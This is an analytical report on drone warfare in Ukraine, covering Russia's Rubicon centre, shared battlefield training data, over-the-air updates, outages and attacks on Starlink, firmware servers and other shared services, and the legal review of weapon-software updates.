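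Most of the new posts in Rubicon went to combat. In the spring of 2026 only about 270 people, or 5 per cent of the total, worked in its seven departments, which include research and development. Some officials have tried several times to cut back or remove the research centre. Rubicon's commander had also left for another drone brigade and taken about 600 people with him. A centre that spreads lessons across a whole army is valuable, but it can quickly lose that function when commanders want more strikes in the short term.

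### Whether Kyiv should copy Rubicon

Kirichenko's article appeared on the website of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, though the views are his own. He argues that Ukraine must adopt key parts of the Rubicon model. He wants Kyiv to train more crews, share front-line experience more systematically, and give its drone units what they need to hunt Russian operators. Despite the article's title, he doesn't think the drone war has turned decisively in Russia's favour. He accepts that Ukraine's decentralised system helps it innovate, but objects that so many volunteer groups, start-ups and workshops are hard to coordinate.

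Zagorodnyuk is closer to those who credit decentralisation. He argues that Ukraine's simple drones succeed because units use them in large numbers, connect them to a shared picture of the battle and keep adapting them to conditions at the front. People who hold this view can reasonably worry that a Ukrainian Rubicon would take the best crews from the brigades, favour a few approved designs and leave less room for another unit like Khartiia. In Lazer and Friedman's simulations, groups that shared information slowly found better answers to hard problems, which offers some support for keeping the workshops separate.

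Kirichenko is mainly concerned with spreading good methods and Zagorodnyuk with finding them, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Ukraine could teach proven tactics centrally and still let each brigade work with its own engineers. They disagree mainly over whether a centre can spread methods without making it harder to find new ones. Rubicon's experience with borrowed crews is a reason for caution about how a centre is staffed, but it isn't evidence against systematic teaching. Kirichenko has the better case on systematic teaching, because nearly two years is a long time for a useful method to spread from one brigade to the rest of an army.

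Kirichenko's evidence is weaker on whether Rubicon's structure explains its success. Rubicon is well funded, pays its members about as much as special forces earn and could at first choose its recruits carefully. Suppose an ordinary crew hits three vehicles a month and a Rubicon crew hits six. If better pilots and more drones would have raised the ordinary crew's total to five anyway, Rubicon's structure accounts for only one of the three extra hits. Kirichenko quotes the Ukrainian commander Yurii Fedorenko, who says that Rubicon can expand with money and manpower that Ukraine can't match.

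Russia also sends Rubicon, along with other reinforcements, to the places it considers most important. In the second half of 2025, several Rubicon detachments supported the attack around Pokrovsk and Dobropillia, and Russia moved naval infantry to the same area. Ukraine also reinforced this sector, with some of its best drone units, assault regiments and special forces, and contained the advance near Dobropillia. Because both sides sent so many other forces, it is impossible to tell from the map how much ground Rubicon's drone crews won.

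Foreign supply further complicates the comparison. Kirichenko writes that China and Iran gave Russia vital components and drone designs. But when CSIS examined 705 processors, memory chips, sensors and similar parts from Russian unmanned systems, more than half came from companies based in the United States and less than 9 per cent from China. Both accounts can be true, because CSIS counted electronics that support artificial intelligence, not motors, batteries or optical fibre. Ukraine also built many of its early drones from Chinese parts, so the comparison depends on how much more Russia could buy than Ukraine, and at what price.

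Ukraine and Russia differ in all these respects at once, so the outcome of the war can't show how much structure mattered. A comparison within one army would be more informative. Russia could measure the results of ordinary crews before and after Rubicon trained them, and compare them with the results of similar crews still waiting for the course. Neither army appears to have published such a comparison.

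### Five million labelled frames

For machine learning, the roles are partly reversed, because Ukraine has built a large central pool of data. Much of it comes from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to combine drone video and reports into one picture of the battlefield. The team behind DELTA also built Avengers Labs, a platform for training recognition models. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform holds 5 million frames in which people have marked tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, and the ministry keeps adding more.

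Some news reports misreport the 5 million frames as 5 million videos. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would make only about 56 hours of continuous film. If the ministry chose the frames from many flights, they are more useful than that much continuous film, because a model learns little more from a thousand consecutive pictures of one tank than from a few of them. But the collection would not help a model recognise a new decoy that appears in none of the frames.

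Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies on 12 March 2026, as reported in Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). Then defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov spoke of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*. The ministry later announced access to the training platform itself for Ukrainian companies, in August, and about 30 were using it by November. More than 100 have access to a separate collection, Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. The Dataroom focused at first on detecting and intercepting Shahed-type drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*.

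Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs through an agreement of 24 August 2026. The agreement, published as the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, is not legally binding, but it commits the two countries to start with pilot projects, check systems jointly and respect each other's control over data. The first project in the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* uses Ukrainian data to help turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at British bases, and has little to do with drones. Janes reported a few days later that Britain was considering using the data to identify targets and support decisions.

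On 25 September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, particularly for drones that must work without communications or satellite navigation. Ukraina.ru, a Russian outlet hostile to Kyiv, reported that Denmark joined Britain as a partner in November at a NATO event in Izmir.

### Training on data that stays in Ukraine's hands

A company that wants to use the platform must first pass a check of its owners and managers, which excludes those with ties to Russia. It then works in a closed computing environment, or sandbox, where it trains a model of its own design on the labelled frames. The company leaves with the weights, but the frames stay in the sandbox. In return for free access, it must license the software it develops to the Ukrainian army.

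This resembles federated learning in that the model goes to the data. But the pictures are already in one collection, and no server averages models trained on many drones. Each company trains its own model, so the data is centralised while model-building is distributed, and the models could reach the front by many routes.

The arrangement protects the footage, but it also stops companies from searching the whole archive freely, which makes it harder for them to find wrong labels. One labelling mistake could therefore pass into the models of all 30 firms, so their competing designs offer less protection against common-mode failure than you would expect from their number.

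The data also arrives late. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian ministry removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. If the delay were 30 days and the enemy changed its decoys every 30 days, a British company would always be training on the previous set. The delay matters little for recognising a tank in fog or snow, which looks much the same from month to month, but lessons about new decoys will probably have to come from people close to the front.

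Russia has at least one design for retraining drone models closer to the units that use them. Kronshtadt's Mushtra-E system is supposed to take in a unit's own drone pictures, check them, retrain the model and load it back on to the drones. It has versions for airbases, field units and headquarters, which can be linked in a hierarchy. Using only a unit's own pictures keeps sensitive images within the unit and makes data poisoning harder, though an enemy can still put decoys in front of the cameras. All of this is the manufacturer's description, and Kronshtadt's record with swarms is a good reason to wait for evidence from the field.

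### Did the retrained models do better?

Ukrainian forces use models trained on combat footage. The clearest case is the detection software in DELTA, which processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and marks objects for people to examine. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that the software finds 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. 24tv.ua's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ* describes the last step for software on the drones themselves, which is to load the checked model on to the onboard computer. The operator chooses a type of target, such as armoured vehicles, and the drone can steer itself through the final approach even if jamming has cut the link.

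It is much harder to establish whether retraining made these models better. In September 2024, Portfolio's *Megkeseríti az oroszok életét Ukrajna új játékszere* reported that new data kept improving an earlier Avengers model, especially for vehicles that were partly hidden or matched their background, but it gave no figures. The ministry says that real footage "significantly improves" recognition in the Dataroom models, but doesn't say by how much. Its 70 per cent score has no earlier score to compare it with, and the ministry doesn't explain how missed targets were counted.

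The figure also leaves out false alarms. The head of a company that trained a model on the platform told The New York Times that false signals in training were below 5 per cent. That could mean the share of alarms that were false, or the share of empty frames that raised an alarm. Suppose 100 of 10,000 frames contain a target and a model finds 70 of them. At 5 per cent, the first reading gives about four false alarms, while the second gives 495, so only one alarm in eight is real. A model with that many false alarms could still be useful to an analyst who checks each one, but not to a drone searching for targets without a link.

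The Russian makers of the Lancet attack drone appear to have retrained its recognition software on larger and better sets of images. CSIS infers this from reported upgrades, including better aim at vehicles' weak points. But video of a hit can't show whether the model, the sensor or the pilot has improved. Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of a Lancet striking a fast-moving boat, presented as a success of the improved drone, thought a person had probably steered it to the end.

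Ukraine could settle the matter for its own models fairly easily. It would need about 1,250 targets per model to distinguish one that finds 75 per cent of targets from one that finds 70 per cent, with the usual allowance for chance. It would need fewer if it tested both models on the same video. The ministry says that DELTA records more than 6,600 targets hit every day, so examples are plentiful. Finding the targets that both models missed would be harder, because people would have to go through a sample of the footage frame by frame.

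### Updates for DevDroid's ground robots

Software updates can also spread lessons without retraining. DevDroid updates its ground robots remotely every few weeks. RBC-Ukraine, citing Business Insider, reports that the company can make some fixes within minutes, and that it can test a new feature with one military unit and send it to all its systems within a week. This is a short form of staged release. It combines Ukraine's close contact with units with a quick way to update every machine of the same make, which the workshops often lack.

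Major hardware changes come about twice a year, and regular software updates come every three weeks. If problems turn up at random times, one that needs new parts waits three months on average for the next major upgrade, while one that can be fixed in a regular software update waits about ten days. A maker therefore has good reason to put as much of a robot's behaviour as possible into software.

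A software upgrade to Droid Box in August 2026 gave a remotely steered machine a simple form of hybrid control. RBC-Ukraine reported that the operator can now set a route through a wood or tunnel where the signal fails. The robot drives that stretch by itself and returns control to the operator when the link is restored. The company didn't say whether it sent this upgrade over the air.

DevDroid has also added software that helps operators detect and identify targets, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. The same update channel could deliver new model weights for this software, but the company has publicly described only new features and repairs. This account comes only from the company and doesn't include the share of robots that had installed an update by the end of the week.

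## Failures and break-ins at shared services

DevDroid's update channel can improve every robot the company has sold within a week, but a bad update could spread just as fast. The robots also depend on shared communication links, which can fail for all of them at once. Since 2022, several services that supply software or communications to large numbers of machines have failed or been attacked. Enough information is public to compare how far the damage spread, what users relied on instead and how long recovery took.

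### The attack on the "1001" servers

Russian forces widely use the Mavic 3, a civilian quadcopter from the Chinese maker DJI. Its factory software limits height and distance, blocks flight in some zones and broadcasts a signal that lets detectors find the drone. In the summer of 2023, a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front produced replacement firmware, "1001", which removes the limits, stops the broadcast and lets the drone fly without satellite navigation.

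Oleg Shakirov explains in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that the group never offered the firmware for download. Drones have to go to a service centre, where a technician installs it from a laptop supplied by the group, known as a terminal. The terminals get new versions from the group's servers. This arrangement seems meant to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians, although copies have reportedly leaked. By August 2024 there were more than 400 centres, some close to the front.

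In July 2025, attackers broke into the servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and shut the servers down. The group then told the centres to stop using their terminals until further notice, in case the attackers could still reach them. The attack and this precaution together stopped conversions at hundreds of places at once. Drones that already had the firmware presumably kept flying, since it was stored on board.

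Shakirov estimates that the pause held up 500 to 560 conversions a day. He calculated this from the totals the group and its service centres had announced, which were 100,000 drones in August 2024, 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 at the end of May. Nobody has verified these totals. Shakirov finds them plausible because they imply only one or two drones a day at each centre, but the analyst Sam Bendett had questioned an earlier claim of 90,000. If the group counted drones that came back for a newer version, the pause held up fewer new conversions.

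A ten-day pause would have delayed 5,000 to 5,600 drones. Some of them could have used other replacement firmware, which Shakirov mentions as a reason the attack did not cause complete paralysis. It is unclear how long the pause lasted. The Record wrote later that month, in a report on an attack on the Russian drone maker Gaskar Group, that the "1001" systems had been disabled "briefly", but gave no date for their return.

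The developers say that the attackers did not alter the firmware. At first they called the risk of hidden code "extremely low", according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. They later checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and reported no changes. That check covers the whole break-in only if the intruders had been inside for less than a week, and no outsider appears to have confirmed the result.

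Nobody claimed the attack, though Shakirov thinks Ukrainian military intelligence is a reasonable guess. In February 2024 the agency had claimed a similar attack on COS Project, which makes firmware for drone controllers and monitors. Shakirov writes that users couldn't update their controllers through the project's servers. Kyiv Post, apparently describing the same attack, reported that a server used to tell friend from foe stopped working and that Russian forces lost access to their drones. Losing access would ground a fleet, which is more serious than the nuisance of late updates. The claim that Russian forces lost access comes from the side that says it carried out the attack, so it needs more evidence than the claim about updates.

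### Two and a half hours without Starlink

Starlink, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, carries much of the Ukrainian army's communications and guides some of its drones. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025. At 10.41 pm on 24 July 2025, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was "down across the entire front". It was working again by about 1.05 am.

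A global Starlink outage that Ukraine says hit its military communications involved no attack. A SpaceX vice-president blamed it on a failure of the internal software services that run the core of the network, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab News, *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025). Ukrainian officials say Russian troops were also using Starlink widely at the time, so the fault probably hit both armies.

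Ukrainian drone units could still operate, but less well. Brovdi said they flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. One drone commander said his unit had to postpone several operations. The founder of OCHI, which collects video from thousands of drone crews, called dependence on cloud services a "huge risk" and wanted local networks that work without the internet.

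A shorter outage on 15 September 2025 again affected the whole front, with trouble also reported worldwide. Army Recognition's *Starlink disruption exposes limits of Ukrainian battlefield reliance on U.S. private company* reports that some crews delayed their flights and others went back to line-of-sight radio, whose range is limited by hills and the horizon. Service returned gradually that day.

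In an outage like the one in July, every crew loses its Starlink link in the same minute, so a battalion can't borrow a neighbour's connection, and any drone that needs the link to get home is at risk. Average availability doesn't reflect this. Two outages of that length would put the link out of action for about 0.06 per cent of a year, which is excellent by the standard of the earlier link-quality calculation.

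### Cutting off the Russians

Russia began fitting Starlink terminals to its drones in large numbers around January 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. SpaceX did not provide Starlink inside Russia, but the service worked over Ukraine, even far behind the front. Jamming had little effect on the link, so Ukraine's defence ministry asked SpaceX for help.

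The first measure was a speed limit for every terminal in Ukraine. Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* reports that it applied to terminals moving faster than 90 km/h for more than two minutes, while the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) gives the limit as 72 km/h. Either limit would cut off most fixed-wing drones. Ground robots, which travel at 5 to 15 km/h, and robot boats, which cruise at about 45 km/h, could stay connected.

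The limit also affected Ukraine's own faster drones, so Kyiv planned to have soldiers register Ukrainian terminals through the DELTA system, which would let SpaceX tell them from the rest. Russian bloggers complained that their drones now either lost the link or had to fly slowly enough to be shot down. Russia's fallback was to relay signals from drone to drone, a method it had already used to attack a train about 140 km from Kyiv.

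This outage had no repair date for Russia, because the network's owner had chosen to deny service to its working terminals. The decision helped Ukraine, which had earlier lost service in a similar way. According to Ukrainska Pravda, SpaceX shut down the terminals in the middle of an early Ukrainian attack by robot boats because Musk feared that the war would escalate.

### The Starshield speed limit

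To escape the new limit, Ukrainian units used special accounts on Starshield, the more secure military version of Starlink. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says the US defence department manages Starshield. On the night of 14 October 2026, drones on these accounts began to lose their connections when they flew too fast, and at least three units lost contact at about 75 km/h. That speed is close to the general limit, so the accounts may have temporarily lost their exemption.

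One unit had dozens of attack drones on their way to targets when the failure came, and many fell, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian military lost millions of dollars’ worth of drones*, which relays The New York Times. The unit lost more than $1 million worth of weapons and suspended operations, including strikes on command posts and fuel depots, for another three days. A soldier in another battalion told a Ukrainian outlet that his unit had first blamed the weather. That unit kept its drones and warned others not to launch, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports, so the lesson spread between units that night without software.

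Other units lost their link intermittently. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Reaction Corps saw it drop for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). At 120 km/h, a drone travels about 670 metres in 20 seconds. The gap might barely affect a drone with onboard software to hold its course, but a pilot steering by video can't see where the drone is going for that distance.

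Militarnyi reports that the threshold rose to 160 km/h on 15 October, but Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) says it fell from 160 km/h to between 60 and 80 km/h that day and rose again the next. Ukraine reported a return to full speed, above 400 km/h, on 24 October.

Jet-powered Russian drones were the main worry, because interceptors limited to 160 km/h struggle to catch them. But the measured effect was small. The Institute for the Study of War found that Ukraine's interception rate against these drones fell from 77 to about 74 per cent, as reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems*. The rate does not show where the interceptions took place, which matters because crews who intercept later have less time for a second attempt. When the limit returned in November, a Ukrainian diplomat said that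 his country could intercept jet drones only once they had entered territory it controlled, according to UNN's *Starshield restrictions in Ukraine continue*.

It is unclear who gave the order. The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026), a Reuters report, says it came from inside the White House. *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) reports that President Trump denied any White House involvement. Musk wrote that Ukraine had breached Starlink's terms by using it for drone strikes and "that loophole was closed last week", but he has also said that the use of Starshield is up to the US government.

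In November, President Zelensky announced that the limit was back, at 161 km/h. According to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026), SpaceX denied imposing restrictions and blamed a technical issue. Zelensky didn't believe it. The limit is exactly 100 miles an hour when rounded to the nearest km/h, which looks much more like a setting than a breakdown, since a breakdown is unlikely to begin at that speed along the whole front.

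If so, the limit was in effect an update, and someone outside the Ukrainian army had the authority to make it. The army could test every model on its drones and approve all their code, and still have no control over the setting that determined whether they could fly fast.

Ukraine and its allies have been looking for alternatives to Starlink. Serhii Sternenko, whose fund supplies drones to the army, says that on one day in November none of the drones using Starlink reached a Russian drone base, while drones with another system hit it. He was promoting his fund's system, but the comparison involves the same target on the same day. Telegraf's *Starshield снова ограничили*, which reports his claim, also describes the Israeli service HiSky, which can redirect a drone in flight but can't carry good live video. A planned Ukrainian network would need at least 100 satellites for continuous cover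 and had one test satellite in orbit by November.

### Jamming a patch at a time

Russia has also jammed the satellite link directly. Ukrainian forces recorded the first case near Kharkiv in 2023 and destroyed the jammer, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications*. Russia began using such jammers repeatedly only in 2026, after Ukraine had started attacking supply lines and fuel depots well behind the front with Starlink-guided drones.

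Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, estimates that each Russian Starlink jammer covers about 20 square kilometres and costs about $1 million. He says the jammers are suitable for guarding a warehouse or a substation but not a highway, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia is jamming Starlink. Will this hinder Ukraine?*, which relays the German broadcaster DW. Soldiers told DW that the jamming weakened their connections but that the army had lost no drones to it.

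A jammer also gives away its position by transmitting. By July, Ukrainian intelligence had identified about ten and the army had destroyed at least two, according to Bodnar's *Russia has begun jamming Starlink*. One crew commander said that drones with Starlink flew normally again as soon as his side hit the jammer. Russia responded by building more and hiding them better. By November, Beskrestnov estimated that each jammer covered 25 square kilometres, Mukhina (2026) reports in *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*.

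To jam a strip 1,000 km long and 100 km deep, Russia would need 5,000 jammers, each covering 20 square kilometres. They would cost $5 billion, and Ukraine could target each of them. In October, a settings change disrupted fast drones across a comparable area overnight, at no obvious cost to whoever ordered it.

### Viasat's modems and CrowdStrike's file

One civilian case shows how large such failures can become. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. In *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), Viasat reported that the attackers had reached the part of the network that manages the modems and sent commands that left tens of thousands of them unable to connect. Several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine and the rest elsewhere in Europe. The United States, Britain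 and the European Union later blamed Russia.

Recovery took weeks, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March. The damage stayed within one section of the network that served ordinary customers, and government users on a separately managed section kept their service. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, but they kept generating electricity under their own automatic control. A drone that can finish its task without a link can likewise keep working during an outage.

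The attack closely resembles one on a weapons fleet in that the attackers used a channel meant for managing devices to disable a great many of them on the day it mattered most. But the devices were modems in fixed places, and the attackers only had to stop them working. Making thousands of armed drones attack chosen targets would be much harder.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused a larger failure with no attacker involved. Its program monitors customers' computers for intrusions, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe what to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made the program try to read a 21st value where only 20 existed. The program crashed, which made Windows crash too. Microsoft estimated that the failure affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all those running Windows.

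CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand. About 99 per cent of the Windows machines running the program were back online after ten days. Computers that were switched off during the 78 minutes were unharmed, as drones stored in crates with their power off would be.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that an automated check passed the faulty file because the check itself had a fault. CrowdStrike then sent the file to all customers at once. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but not files of this kind, which the company has since begun releasing in stages.

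This is the closest civilian match to a fleet's release layer, and an example of the common-mode failure calculated earlier. It also weakens the idea, on which Lockheed Martin's process for Aegis partly relies, that an update is safe if it leaves the certified code alone. The CrowdStrike file contained data, much like a new entry in a mission data file, and it exposed a fault already in approved code. The consequences are worse for a drone, which is lost if its software crashes in flight, than for an office computer, which can wait for a technician.

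### Fault, owner's decision and enemy action

| Case | Cause | Who lost service | What still worked | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1001" servers, July 2025 | Attack | Hundreds of service centres | Converted drones, other firmware | No date published |
| Starlink, 24 July 2025 | Software fault | Users along the whole front and worldwide | Flights without video, strike drones as scouts | About 2.5 hours |
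| Starlink, 15 September 2025 | Probably a fault | The same | Line-of-sight radio | The same day |
| Starlink, February 2026 | Owner's decision, at Ukraine's request | Russian users, and Ukraine's fast drones | Slow flight, relays between drones | None for Russia; special accounts for Ukraine |
| Starshield, October 2026 | Apparently a decision, by a disputed party | Ukraine's fast drones | Slow drones, other links | Ten days, until the limit returned in November |
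| Starlink jamming, 2026 | Enemy action | Drones within about 20 square km of a jammer | Other routes and links | At once when the jammer was destroyed |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Attack | Tens of thousands of modems | A separate section for government users | Weeks |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update | 8.5 million computers | Computers that were switched off | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, days to repair the machines |

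A fault in a shared service happens at random, and the owner wants to repair it. It often affects both sides, as Starlink's probably did in July 2025. An owner can deliberately deny service to one army, or only to that army's fast drones, for as long as the owner likes. An enemy can choose when to attack, but has to break into the service or put equipment where the other side can shoot at it.

Users can't always tell why a link has failed when they need to know. On the first night in October, bad weather, a software fault, a jammer or an order from Washington could each have caused the same dead link. Each cause calls for a different response, such as waiting, finding the jammer or telephoning an ally.

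The right backup depends on what causes the outage. If a force has two links, each working 99 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, both are down for less than an hour a year. If everything that stops one also stops the other, the force has no link for about 88 hours a year. A second American satellite company would protect Ukraine from a fault at SpaceX, but perhaps not from a decision by the US government. A service from another country would cover both risks, though a jammer that works on one satellite signal may also work on the other. Onboard autonomy protects against all of these for as long as the task needs no new orders, so it is the most valuable backup for a drone already in the air.

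### Units that fail one by one

Avoiding shared services also carries risks. An enemy can jam, capture or copy independent units one at a time, and has many chances to do so in a long war. Ukraine learned of the Russian Starlink drones from terminals in their wreckage. The "1001" group's hundreds of laptops carry a similar risk, because one stolen or sold laptop might be enough to leak the firmware.

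Flaws in independent units also take longer to fix. If the group had found a dangerous flaw in its firmware and had to recall all 250,000 drones it claimed, updating them at 560 a day would have taken 446 days. Even if each of 400 centres could have updated ten drones a day, the recall would have taken about two months, and many of the drones would have been destroyed first. An update sent over the air could reach connected drones within hours. But if the new version were the flawed one, the slower process would limit the damage, because only 560 drones would receive it on the first day instead of all of them.

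A shared service tends to fail rarely, but each failure affects everyone who uses it. The constant small losses of independent units may add up to more over a year, though no published figures from Ukraine compare the two. The $1 million that one unit lost in October is striking mainly because it happened in a single night.

### Has an enemy taken over a fleet through its updates?

No public case shows an enemy taking control of an armed fleet through its update channel. The attack on the "1001" servers came closest, since the intruders reached the computers that supplied the firmware and could display their own text on the terminals. The developers say the intruders went no further. Viasat's attackers sent harmful commands to tens of thousands of devices, but those were modems. The Starshield limit changed how a whole class of armed drones could fly, but it came from the provider's side.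 None of these cases involved data poisoning.

The lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that no such attack has happened. A force that discovered a backdoor in its drones would have good reason not to disclose it, and an attacker who had planted one would save it for an important battle. The attack would also be harder against drones that accept only updates with a valid digital signature, unless the intruder had the signing key. The public cases do show that attackers look for these servers. Besides the attacks on Russian firmware, The Record reports that Ukraine accused Russian hackers in 2022 of targeting DELTA with information-stealing malware. Ukrainian officials said they had stopped that campaign while the hackers were still preparing it, and that attempts on the system continue.

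## Who may change a fleet's software, and after what tests

Ukraine had no control over the speed limit that brought down its fast drones on Starshield. The United States has tried to prevent such dependence in its own forces. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make sure no company or adversary can disable an AI system they rely on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

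The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. No new text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the best guide to the rules.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

Under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems that operators supervise are exempt from this requirement.

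A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that it falls outside their approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially". If the officials had approved a drone that hunts tanks by itself, an update that added supply trucks to its targets would clearly need a new review. New weights that reject the inflatable dummy would leave the targets the same but change the algorithm and respond to a new countermeasure, so officials could reasonably decide either way. They have little precedent to guide them, as Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that it was unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through the review, and a spokesperson had said in 2019 that none had yet needed to.

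The testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests must go through appropriate testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers also look for new operating states, a check that suits changes to ordinary software better than changes to weights. For example, a drone might have three states: searching, tracking and attacking. New weights could keep all three but change which images move the drone from tracking to attacking, and a tester who looked only for new states would miss that change.

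The directive also requires developers to show, before fielding, that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But it sets no time limit or pass mark, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

No separate rule covers weapons that learn in service. Read literally, the testing clause applies to a drone that retrains itself as well as one that receives a file from a laboratory, since the software changes in both cases. The drone could train on board but could not use the new weights until somebody had tested them. Drones that install a shared model as soon as they agree on it would violate the clause.

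The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. As written, the waiver doesn't cover the tests after a change or the legal review of modifications.

Commanders in the field need the senior officials' approval to modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it out of the exempt categories. Sometimes only a setting keeps a weapon in its category. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole attack by themselves, but operators reportedly still make the final decision. The size of an update is a poor guide to how much approval it needs. Removing the operator's decision might take a few bytes and would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, while a 12 MB change to a model's weights might leave the weapon's category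 unchanged.

### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and of modifications to them.

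Article 36 sets no threshold for how much a weapon must change to count as new. A sensible test is whether the update alters something the earlier review relied on. Reviewers will have relied on evidence that the drone can tell military vehicles from civilian ones where the force means to use it. A new radio frequency doesn't affect that evidence, but new weights may, even if their makers only wanted to fix the problem with the dummy. Engineers therefore have to test the update before lawyers can tell whether it needs a review.

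Lawyers could also approve a range of behaviour instead of a single version. For instance, any version that mistakes civilian vehicles for targets less than once in 1,000 times could be released without a new review. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a version meets this limit, engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles, taken in the conditions the drones will meet, and find that it mistakes none of them for targets.

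Some analysts want legal reviews to cover more than the drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. If states accepted this, updating this software on a headquarters server would require a legal review even if nothing on the drones changed, which would matter most for centrally controlled fleets.

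### The Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has defined unpredictable weapons as those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A drone that keeps changing its own weights during a campaign could easily meet this definition, because it is no longer running the software that was tested. Weekly updates are easier to justify if each version is tested before release, since the drone's weights then stay the same until the next update.

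States discuss such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it as a missed opportunity.

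About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a measure. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

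The experts already have draft text, but according to Just Security, disagreement over how to define the weapons has been one of the main obstacles to agreement. Under principles that states endorsed in 2019, humans remain responsible for the use of weapons throughout a system's life cycle, including after an update. But the principles aren't binding and set no test for updates. A specific international rule on learning in service is therefore unlikely before late 2028. Until then, the general law on the conduct of war applies, along with each country's own rules.

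### One office, many commanders or a standing rule

The Pentagon plans to put the forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests (The National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Neither article identifies who would release software updates, though such a command would be a natural choice as the single authority for them.

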